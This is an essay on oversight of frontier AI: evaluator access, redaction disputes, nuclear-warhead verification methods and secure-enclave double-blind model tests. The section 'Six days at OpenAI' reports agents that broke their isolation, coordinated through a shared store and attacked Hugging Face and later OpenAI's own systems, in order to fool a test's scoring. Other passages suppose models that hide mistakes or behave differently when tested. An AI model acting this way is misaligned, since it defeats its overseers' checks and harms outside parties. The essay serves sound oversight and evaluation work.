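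Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended building these assessments around a list of specific claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute. With such a list, the developer can refuse a request for files that bear on none of the claims, and the evaluator can name the claim that a refusal leaves unchecked. Apollo had also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which probably made it easier for Meinke to complain before the assessment was finished.

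A review's timing can also reveal a company's release plans. If outsiders arrive only before a release, they, and perhaps others, can infer that a new model is coming. Reviews on a regular schedule reveal less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed companies as a whole over a fixed period, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

### Observers, rivals and conversations with staff

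Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees observe embedded teams. An observer might stop an evaluator from opening an irrelevant file, but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations for this reason. If evaluators use company computers, the developer can supervise them less obtrusively by logging every file they open. The log would help trace a leak, but it would also show the developer what the evaluators were investigating.

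The talks also covered a ban on evaluators working at two AI companies at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have to give one up if the ban applied to organisations. If it applied only to individuals, METR could send separate teams, but their members could still talk to each other at METR's office. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A long cool-off period protects secrets better, but it would keep some of the few people with the skills for this work from inspecting other developers.

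Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since an employee may be guessing or may misremember. But the rule also lets OpenAI hold back a true but embarrassing remark. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

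This works only if staff are willing to talk. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff. In their subsequent letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to work openly with each other and with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, but fear of dismissal could restrict an evaluator's access even if the contract promised much more.

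### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The story appeared two days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, so it describes negotiating positions, which may differ from the final terms.

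Publication could do more than embarrass the companies. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A company also can't make a training method secret again once a report has described it.

If a company controls what evaluators may publish, that could defeat the purpose of giving them inside access. The public can't see the company's files or question its staff, so it learns only what the evaluators are allowed to tell it. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. If a company could remove every unfavourable finding, an approving report would be worthless, because readers would see approval whatever the evaluators had found.

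### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program.

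Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises. They had seven agreed questions and a range of dates set by OpenAI. They originally planned a single two-day visit and received about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

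To test whether this set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity during the attack. The test could not detect messages sent through other channels. The researchers found evidence of such messages, though their scans suggested that these were a small minority.

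The researchers could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The researchers noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI also supplied the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000. An evaluator with employee-like access to files can therefore still depend on the developer to make sense of them.

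OpenAI's redactions were fairly limited. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public one. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from the quotations. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

Readers could reasonably conclude from the report's quotations, counts and account of its own weaknesses that the agents coordinated a large attack and recognised that it went beyond their tasks. The report does not explain why OpenAI's models behaved this way, because the agreed scope excluded that question. One researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. The scope also excluded OpenAI's planned fixes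 and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. These limits probably hindered readers more than the redactions did.

The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their main claims. Redaction marks would not show readers this pressure. A legal right to enter would reduce it, because the next investigation would not depend on an invitation.

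### An estimate without most of its evidence

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

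The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fit a factor of 1.2, and an outsider who saw only the public report could not have told the difference. METR's access was therefore useful even though the underlying figures stayed private.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. In the companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

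Readers could conclude that a team with extensive access had found a large acceleration, and that the company's August wording had understated it. But they could not repeat METR's calculation or judge whether another expert would have reached the same figure. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgement, which suggests that the team was not unanimous. Readers can't examine the evidence to decide who was right.

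An earlier review shows why evaluators need to publish more than their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. Had METR been allowed to publish only "we agree", readers would not have learned about these faults. An evaluator should therefore be free to publish its opinion of the evidence even if it can't publish the evidence itself.

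### When a trade secret is evidence of danger

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a new training method makes a model learn twice as fast but also makes it more likely to hide its mistakes. The method is a valuable trade secret, and publishing it would let competitors copy it along with its fault. If the evaluator keeps quiet, a competitor that discovers the method independently will have no warning, and the public can't judge whether the developer should be using it.

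Public safety is a reason to withhold the training method and also a reason to disclose it, so a contract that merely lists "public safety" as a ground for redaction doesn't settle whether the evaluator may publish the method. The evaluator can often report how frequently the model hid its mistakes without describing the training that caused this. That is enough for readers who want to know whether this model is safe, but much less useful to those who want to know whether other models have the same fault.

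Another option is to show the full evidence to more people without publishing it. A second evaluation team could examine it under the same secrecy rules and state publicly whether it agrees. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter supports this approach and calls for companies to admit several organisations and let them report their disagreements. A conclusion is more convincing when two teams reach it separately, particularly if the developer did not choose both. But showing the evidence to more people also increases the risk of a leak.

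Delaying publication can help if the secret loses its value quickly. A method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and the evaluator could then publish the pages it withheld. But the public would have gone without those pages while the model was in use.

### Redaction rules that could work

A contract can require the developer to give a reason for every redaction and explain what harm publication would cause. "Confidential" is too broad a reason, since nearly everything inside a company is confidential. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but a company can usually find another reason to remove an embarrassing passage. One way to test that reason is to check whether the company has published the same kind of information when the results were good. For example, a developer that advertises its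 models' success rates has a weak case for calling a failure rate on the same test a trade secret.

Someone other than the developer and the evaluator should settle disputes over what the evaluator may publish. California's SB 53, by comparison, lets developers redact their own safety documents. The two sides could jointly appoint a retired judge with a technical adviser before the work begins, when neither knows what the evaluator will find, and each pay half the fee in advance. The judge would have to read the disputed passage, keep it secret, and rule by a deadline, perhaps 15 days. If the judge missed it, the evaluator could publish the rest of the report and mark the gap. This would protect the secret and keep the developer from delaying the whole report by prolonging an argument about one paragraph.

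Someone also has to keep the full report, in case an accident later raises the question of what the evaluators knew. The developer and the judge could each hold an encrypted copy, and the public version could include the original's hash, so the evaluator would not need to store the secrets.

Finally, the published report should explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Suppose an evaluator's draft describes a secret training method and continues:

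> Agents trained this way bypassed a safety control in 9% of test runs, against 2% for the previous version.

The developer asks to remove the description and both percentages. The judge agrees about the description but keeps the percentages, because they would not help a competitor to copy the method. The published version might read:

> Agents trained with a new method bypassed a safety control in 9% of test runs, compared with 2% for the previous version. The developer removed our description of the method, which it considers a trade secret. Our finding about these agents does not depend on that description, but without it readers cannot judge whether other companies' agents have the same fault.

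If the judge had let the developer remove the percentages too, the evaluator could have written that it found an increase but could not show its size. Readers would then have known they were relying on the evaluator's judgement.

Explaining a redaction can itself reveal the redacted information. For example, a note that a conclusion depends on "the unusually small amount of computation used" would tell competitors what the developer wanted to hide. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and OpenAI negotiated wording to describe the redactions. METR also stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important without a description, METR could not honestly have made that statement, and its absence would have been a warning to readers.

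A redaction dispute can take weeks, which is too long if the evaluators find an immediate danger. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board. A contract could also let evaluators send the full evidence to a named government office in an emergency. The people able to stop a dangerous model would then see the evidence without waiting for the dispute over the public version to end.

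Evaluators will still remember any secrets that are redacted from their reports. The developer can withhold its most valuable secrets from them, but some of those may be what the evaluators need to check.

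## Measuring a secret object and releasing only a yes or no

Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on how to check an object that the inspector may not see. Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed nuclear weapons, which inspectors could track by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or require countries to dismantle them. An inspector would then need to know whether a sealed container held a real warhead, because the host could otherwise give up a fake and keep the weapon.

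Warheads emit neutrons and gamma rays, which an instrument outside the container can detect. But a detailed reading would reveal the design and could help another country build a warhead.

An information barrier is meant to let an inspector measure a secret object without seeing the secret data. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) defines the barrier as the hardware, software and procedures that separate a secret measurement from a display that anyone may read. It has to assure the host that no secret data can reach the inspector, and assure the inspector that the display is accurate.

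### TRADS and TRIS

Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, built two well-known examples around the year 2000. The Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) checks whether an object has agreed properties, or attributes. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real.

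| | TRADS | TRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the object contain more than a stated mass of plutonium, and is it weapons-grade? | Do the object's gamma rays match the template for this type of warhead? |
| Detector | Germanium, which separates gamma-ray energies finely | Sodium iodide, which separates them coarsely |
| Data compared | A detailed spectrum | Counts in 16 energy groups, two of which are ignored |
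| Reference warhead | Not needed | Needed to make the template |

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so counting the rays at each energy shows which isotopes are present. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes how the TRADS detector stands one metre from the object and counts for ten minutes. The detector sends the data to a trusted processor, a sealed steel case containing two small computers separated by a metal plate. One computer analyses the secret data, and the other runs the keypad and a display that can show only "yes", "no" or "failure".

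TRIS uses a similar case, in which the two computers communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. After the secret measurement begins, the first computer can send only code numbers, and the second displays the prewritten message for each number. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues describe the rule for a match in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*. For each energy group, the computer divides the difference between the object and the template by the expected uncertainty, then squares the result. The object passes if the average of these squares is below 4, so a typical difference must be less than twice the expected uncertainty.

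TRADS estimated the mass of plutonium well in thin pieces and badly in thick ones. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System* (Mitchell and Tolk, 2000) reports an estimate of about 330 grams of plutonium-239 for a plate that contained 375 grams. For a solid ball containing 2,230 grams, the estimate was only 290, because the outer layers absorb most of the gamma rays from inside. The threshold would have to be below 290 grams for the ball to pass, and a host could then present a thin plate containing about 330 grams in place of the ball and keep the other 1,900 grams.

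This illustrates a general weakness of checking attributes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. A template is harder to fool because the whole pattern has to match.

Sandia tested template matching in 1997 at Los Alamos National Laboratory and at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles its warheads. Seager and colleagues considered the matching robust and found that it revealed no classified information. But the 1997 version ran on an ordinary laptop, which an inspector can't easily check for hidden changes.

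In 2000, American scientists demonstrated another system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. They first measured two non-secret plutonium samples with the data in plain view, then closed the barrier to hide the data and measured a component of a nuclear weapon. The Russians then picked one of the two samples for the Americans to measure again, to show that the closed system still gave consistent results. Russian scientists also built a system, and *Testing the AVNG* describes its red and green lights, which show whether an object contains plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether it is weapons-grade.

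These trials showed that a device can measure a secret object and display only an agreed result, but not that a suspicious inspector should believe the display. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Russian visitors could not check the American equipment for themselves, and that nobody had yet successfully authenticated any information barrier.

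### Whoever handles the device last

A device supplied by the inspector might contain a hidden memory or transmitter that leaks the secret, while one supplied by the host might have a hidden circuit that displays "yes" for a fake. The two sides can design and build the device together, but whoever is last alone with it could still alter it. Sandia's designers gave priority to protecting the host's secrets and had the host supply the equipment, which left the inspector with the harder problem of confirming that it hadn't been rigged.

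The inspector can't solve this by opening the device after the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues explain that once a detector and its computers have handled secret data, the host has to treat them as secret, even after the warhead has left the room. Both sides can test the equipment on harmless samples before the measurement, but a hidden circuit could stay inactive during those tests and switch on only when a warhead was present.

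An open design lets the inspector read all the software in advance. To check that the device contains the same software, the inspector types a new number into the keypad, and the device hashes the number together with its software. The hash has to match one from an identical device that the inspector trusts. Because the number is new each time, a tampered device can't reuse an old hash. But it could keep a clean copy of the software to hash while running a different program, so the inspector has to check the hardware as well.

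Simple hardware makes that easier. Glaser and colleagues built a prototype around a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. They stored its template on a punched card, which a basic machine can read. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* describes another American project that used off-the-shelf equipment, which made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

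Joint custody is meant to stop either side from being alone with the device. The parties can keep it in a vault under surveillance, put seals on it and require a password from each side to start it. TRIS also has a form of joint custody for its template. The host and the inspector each supply a secret random number, and the device uses both to make the key that signs the template. Neither side can work out the key alone, so the host can't replace the template with a signed measurement of a fake.

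The steel case helps to reveal tampering because its welds contain random crystal patterns, which a scanner can record in about ten minutes and compare with an earlier scan. But Weber, Strother and colleagues found in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the original TRIS had left the instrument that sorts the gamma rays outside the protected case, and that the software check missed the data in one chip. Sandia has revised the system twice, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe the latest version in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

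Random selection lets an inspector examine equipment without opening the device that measured the warhead. Suppose the host builds ten devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host altered one device, the chance that it was used on the warhead is only 1 in 10. If the host altered two or more, the inspector takes home at least one of them.

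This works only if the inspector can recognise an altered device. Philippe and colleagues warn of changes that even dismantling the device might not reveal (*Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, proceedings of an INMM workshop on nuclear verification, 2014). For example, a manufacturer could alter the impurities that control how a transistor behaves without changing the visible wiring. The researchers thought strong barriers were possible but that truly sceptical hosts and inspectors might never accept them.

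### What a yes or no can still reveal

Even a device that works as intended leaks information if its verdict depends on the secret. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues simulated an object containing caesium and one of two other isotopes. The host wanted to prove that the object was genuine without revealing which of the two it contained. With some settings, a display limited to "valid" or "invalid" could leak nearly 0.8 bits of the secret's maximum of one bit.

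The leak depends partly on what the inspector already knows. If the inspector has reason to believe the object is either a genuine item containing cobalt or a fake containing yttrium, the verdict also reveals the isotope. Reinhardt and colleagues propose that the two sides calculate the worst possible leak before they agree on a device. In their example, accepting a narrower range of readings greatly reduced the leak and still gave the inspector a reasonable amount of information about whether the item was genuine.

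An inspector can also bypass the display. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the best information barrier would be useless if someone brought an uncontrolled radiation detector into the room. Even the film badge a worker wears to record radiation exposure would count as one.

### Detectors that never record the secret

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare two warheads without ever recording the secret. It extends to physical objects the kind of zero-knowledge proof that Ana used to convince Ben about her coloured balls.

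In a version with marbles, a host has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, the host secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. The inspector would count 100 whatever the original number was, so the count doesn't reveal it.

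For warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A machine fires neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that get through. Thick or dense parts block more of them, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel containing droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so the host can put some in beforehand, just as it put marbles in the buckets.

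Suppose a genuine warhead should add 3,200 bubbles to one detector. The host secretly preloads it with 1,800, for an expected total of 5,000. A detector behind a thicker part of the warhead should gain only 2,000 bubbles, so the host preloads it with 3,000. If the warhead is genuine, every detector shows about 5,000, so the picture is blank.

Neutrons arrive at random, so the totals vary, typically by the square root of the expected count, or about 71 for a total of 5,000. A fake that adds only 2,700 bubbles to the first detector gives a total of about 4,500, which is 500 too low. That shortfall is about seven times the typical variation, so it stands out.

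The preload has to vary randomly too. If the host put in exactly 1,800 bubbles every time, only the 3,200 that the warhead added would vary, by about 57. An inspector who saw enough repetitions could measure this variation and square it to get the secret number. If the preload also varies by its natural amount, about 42, the total varies by about 71, just as it would if 5,000 neutrons had arrived with no warhead in the way.

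### Why the host can't prepare for a fake

A dishonest host could preload 2,300 bubbles for the fake, so that its total also came to 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector tests the object alongside a warhead known to be genuine. After the host has prepared both sets of detectors, the inspector decides which set to use with which object.

| Inspector's choice | Genuine warhead | Fake |
|---|---|---|
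| The pairing the host hoped for | 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000 | 2,700 + 2,300 = 5,000 |
| The other pairing | 3,200 + 2,300 = 5,500 | 2,700 + 1,800 = 4,500 |

The host can't know which pairing the inspector will choose, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding detection in one round. Preparing both sets for the genuine warhead wouldn't help, because the fake would then fail under either pairing. If they repeat the test with newly prepared detectors each time, the host's chance of avoiding detection through ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

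The inspector can also examine the detectors afterwards. If the warhead is genuine, they contain only the agreed number of bubbles, which the host doesn't need to protect. The inspector can expose them to neutrons again to check that they work, a check that isn't possible with an information barrier that has handled a warhead.

### Experiments and remaining weaknesses

In 2016, researchers at Princeton tested the method on a row of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover, using seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles in each. An arrangement identical to the reference gave results consistent with random variation. Three altered arrangements gave clearly different results. The result for a fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was less clear, because a genuine arrangement would differ from the target by that much about 1.3% of the time. The researchers used no nuclear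 material and tested the objects from only one angle.

Detecting smaller changes requires counting more neutrons, because natural variation is a smaller share of a larger total. It is 1.4% of a total of 5,000 counts but only about 0.6% of a total of 32,000. In computer simulations by Philippe and colleagues, about 1,000 counts could be enough to detect the removal or replacement of a large amount of metal. A 95% chance of detecting that a host had replaced 7% of about 8 kilograms of tungsten with lead might take 32,000.

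Other researchers have tried to avoid storing a full measurement. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes scrambling the measurement physically, without electronics or software. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* describes a device that adds to or subtracts from a running score as each gamma ray arrives, and never collects a spectrum. The device was more than 80% accurate on two test isotopes, but false positives remained a problem.

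The bubble method protects a secret only when everything goes right. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review for Sandia by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, found that honest mistakes could expose the warhead's design. If the neutron machine failed to start, the first detector would still show its preload of 1,800, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000 to learn the secret count of 3,200. A slightly misplaced warhead would produce faint outlines of its parts, and many such small errors could add up to a picture. Even a demonstration that the equipment rejects fakes could reveal part of the preload.

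Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before the inspector counts the bubbles, so that an unusual count no longer shows where in the warhead it came from. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host would check the detectors in private and release them only if they contained no secret. The inspector would then compare them with the developed photographs to make sure the host hadn't changed them.

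The second remedy, however, would let a cheating host call every bad result a mistake, withhold it and ask for another round until it got the pairing it wanted. The agreement would have to limit how many results the host could withhold, or treat a withheld result as a failed test. Repetition is also slow, because one measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements of each object.

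They were more positive about letting the inspector choose equipment and objects at the last minute. This can also work with other kinds of detector, and it reduces how much the inspector has to trust the equipment.

### The first trusted warhead

TRIS and the bubble method can show that two objects match, but not that the reference object is a warhead. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects a host presents could match and still be empty containers. TRADS needs no reference warhead, but it checks only a few properties, which a fake might share.

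The usual proposal is to let the inspector choose a warhead from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a country wouldn't rely on fakes to deter an attack. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes a variation in which inspectors would measure many warheads, including some they picked from deployed missiles. If every warhead matched and at least some of the deployed ones were real, all of them would be real. This argument depends on a judgement about military strategy that inspectors can't confirm with a detector.

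Someone then has to guard the reference. The bubble method needs the real warhead at every inspection, so the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't replaced it since the previous inspection. TRIS needs the warhead only once, because it stores the template, but the template is also secret. Glaser and colleagues use a punched card. Their device displays the card's hash when both sides first test it on the reference warhead, and at later inspections the inspector can check that the hash hasn't changed without seeing the holes. In their trial, a plutonium ball passed all 100 repeat measurements against its template.

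Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate novel physical technique may have applicability* (2016) listed the questions that remained after the cube experiment, including how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead, how to handle the preloaded detectors in a way that satisfied both sides, and how to use neutron beams safely on real weapons.

### Applying this to an AI model

A regulator and a developer can agree on the output before they design the test. For a hazard test, the computer might display only "below the threshold", "not below the threshold" or "test failed to run". The two parties also need to fix the number of tests. They need to fix how long the computer waits before showing a result as well, because a quick answer might reveal something about the model. Glaser and colleagues suggest a fixed waiting time for warhead measurements for the same reason. A limit on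 failed runs would stop the developer from causing a failure whenever it expected a bad score.

The problem of the first trusted warhead has a counterpart too. A matching hash doesn't show that either file is the model customers use.

The two sides must also agree on who may inspect the computer that runs the test. The regulator could study an exact copy of the testing software for as long as it liked, and could choose the computer at random from several supplied by the developer. But the chips that run large models have billions of transistors, so the regulator couldn't examine them as thoroughly as it could a processor from the 1970s. After the test, the computer might still contain the developer's weights or the regulator's questions. The agreement should specify how both sides will erase its memory, and which parts they will destroy if they can't be sure the erasure worked.

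## Testing a secret model with secret questions inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave deals with leftover secrets by encrypting everything in its memory with a key that the chip destroys when the test ends. The chip also signs a report, called an attestation, of the software it has loaded, and each side checks the report before sending its secrets. The two sides don't have to examine the chip's billions of transistors, but they still have to trust the company that made it.

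Chip makers designed enclaves for people who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company could otherwise read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. If the enclave works as intended, the cloud company would need the chip maker's help to do either.

### From the chip's key to the release of the secrets

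The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to make a private key for signing reports, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a forger could sign false reports.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key that encrypts the memory. Someone who copied the memory during the test would get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

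The computer then loads its software in layers: the start-up code, the operating system, and finally the test program. Each layer hashes the next one before starting it. These hashes are called measurements, and the chip signs the attestation that lists them. If somebody had altered the operating system to copy the developer's weights, its measurement would be different.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks on an attestation. The signature must come from a genuine chip, the measurements must match the expected ones, and the report must include a random number the checker has just sent, as in the software check on the warhead instruments. In the hazard test, the developer would make these checks before sending its weights, and the regulator before sending its questions. If any check failed, neither side would send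 anything.

The attestation also contains a new public key made by the enclave. Each side uses this key to encrypt its secrets, so only the enclave it has just checked can read them.

### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

A measurement is useful only if the regulator knows what value to expect. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) describes the simplest solution, which is to write the expected hash into the app, as the messaging service Signal does. But a user still can't tell from the hash what the software does. A developer could publish harmless source code along with the hash of a different program that copies the regulator's questions.

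Reproducible builds close this gap. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into the files that a computer runs. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for example because each file records when it was created. With a reproducible build, anyone who builds the same source gets identical files and therefore the same hash. The regulator can rebuild the software itself or have somebody it trusts do so. If the developer has published the wrong hash, a single honest person who rebuilds the software can expose the mismatch.

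Some software is hard to build identically twice. *Attestable Builds*, by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, proposes building it inside an enclave, which then certifies that a particular program came from particular source code. This adds another enclave that has to work properly.

The trusted computing base is everything that could expose the secrets if it failed. It includes every layer of software in the enclave, so a fault in the operating system can expose the secrets even if the test program is flawless. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor, because the chip maker keeps them secret. But these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one customer. A regulator can also refuse to use a chip whose code is out of date.

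The measurements also have to cover everything that affects how the system behaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues the security firm found in an enclave system built by WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Eight were severe. Some of the issues could have let an insider change the system's behavior without changing the attestation. Meta fully or partly fixed 20 of the issues before launch and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors blamed the way Meta had built the system rather than enclaves themselves, but they expected other companies to make similar mistakes.

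Even a perfect attestation doesn't show whether the test is any good, because a hazard test with badly chosen questions gets the same valid signature as one with excellent questions.

### Code that neither side wants to show

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes both balances, displays the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Each would read the program, check that the enclave has loaded it and enter their own balance.

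A model test is harder because the code may be secret too. The developer's code for running the model can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal the evaluator's methods. If either side hides its code, the other can't tell whether that code sends secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations on an approved list. A model's calculations consist mostly of simple steps, such as adding and multiplying grids of numbers, which open-source libraries supply. The individual steps aren't secret, although their order and arrangement may be. Software checks that the hidden code uses only approved operations, which exclude opening a network connection or writing data to a place it could leave from. The evaluator then knows, without reading the hidden code, that the code can't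 send the test questions anywhere.

Even if the hidden code uses only the arithmetic the list permits, a developer could write it to make the model more cautious during the test than it is for customers. To rule this out, the regulator would also have to check that the developer's public service uses the same code and weights.

### Gemini and the questions Google could not read

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions.

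The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test, using prompts from AILuminate, a collection of hazard tests developed by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

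The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. In OpenMined's procedure, one side rents the enclave, but its only special power over the enclave is the ability to switch it off. Both sides check the attestation. They can also exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so each can write code that works with the other's.

Google DeepMind supplied the weights and the code that ran the model. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in. PySyft runs code only after both sides have approved it and agreed who will receive the results. In this test, AVERI decrypted the model's replies and its staff judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies. Trask and colleagues do not give a score, so the test is evidence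 about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

The protection was weaker than the full design in several ways. Gemini's code depended on Google's own components as well as open-source libraries, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code and that the list of approved operations could not restrict all of it.

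Outsiders also could not reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys that outsiders don't have. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation.

Google was therefore the developer, the owner of the computer, the supplier of its operating system and the verifier of its attestation. The main secret at risk was AVERI's prompts, which Google was not supposed to see. Intel and NVIDIA made the protected chips, so Google wasn't meant to be able to read the memory by itself. But AVERI had to trust Google much more than the design requires in principle. That may be reasonable for test prompts that AVERI can replace. A government with classified questions about nuclear weapons would have good reason to insist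 on a different verifier and on code it could fully inspect or restrict.

### Lawyers, code reviewers and larger models

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than this overhead did.

In 2024 OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Neither side had any real secrets to protect, so a review for a valuable model would probably take much longer. A regulator could save time by approving a standard test program once and then reviewing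 only the changes.

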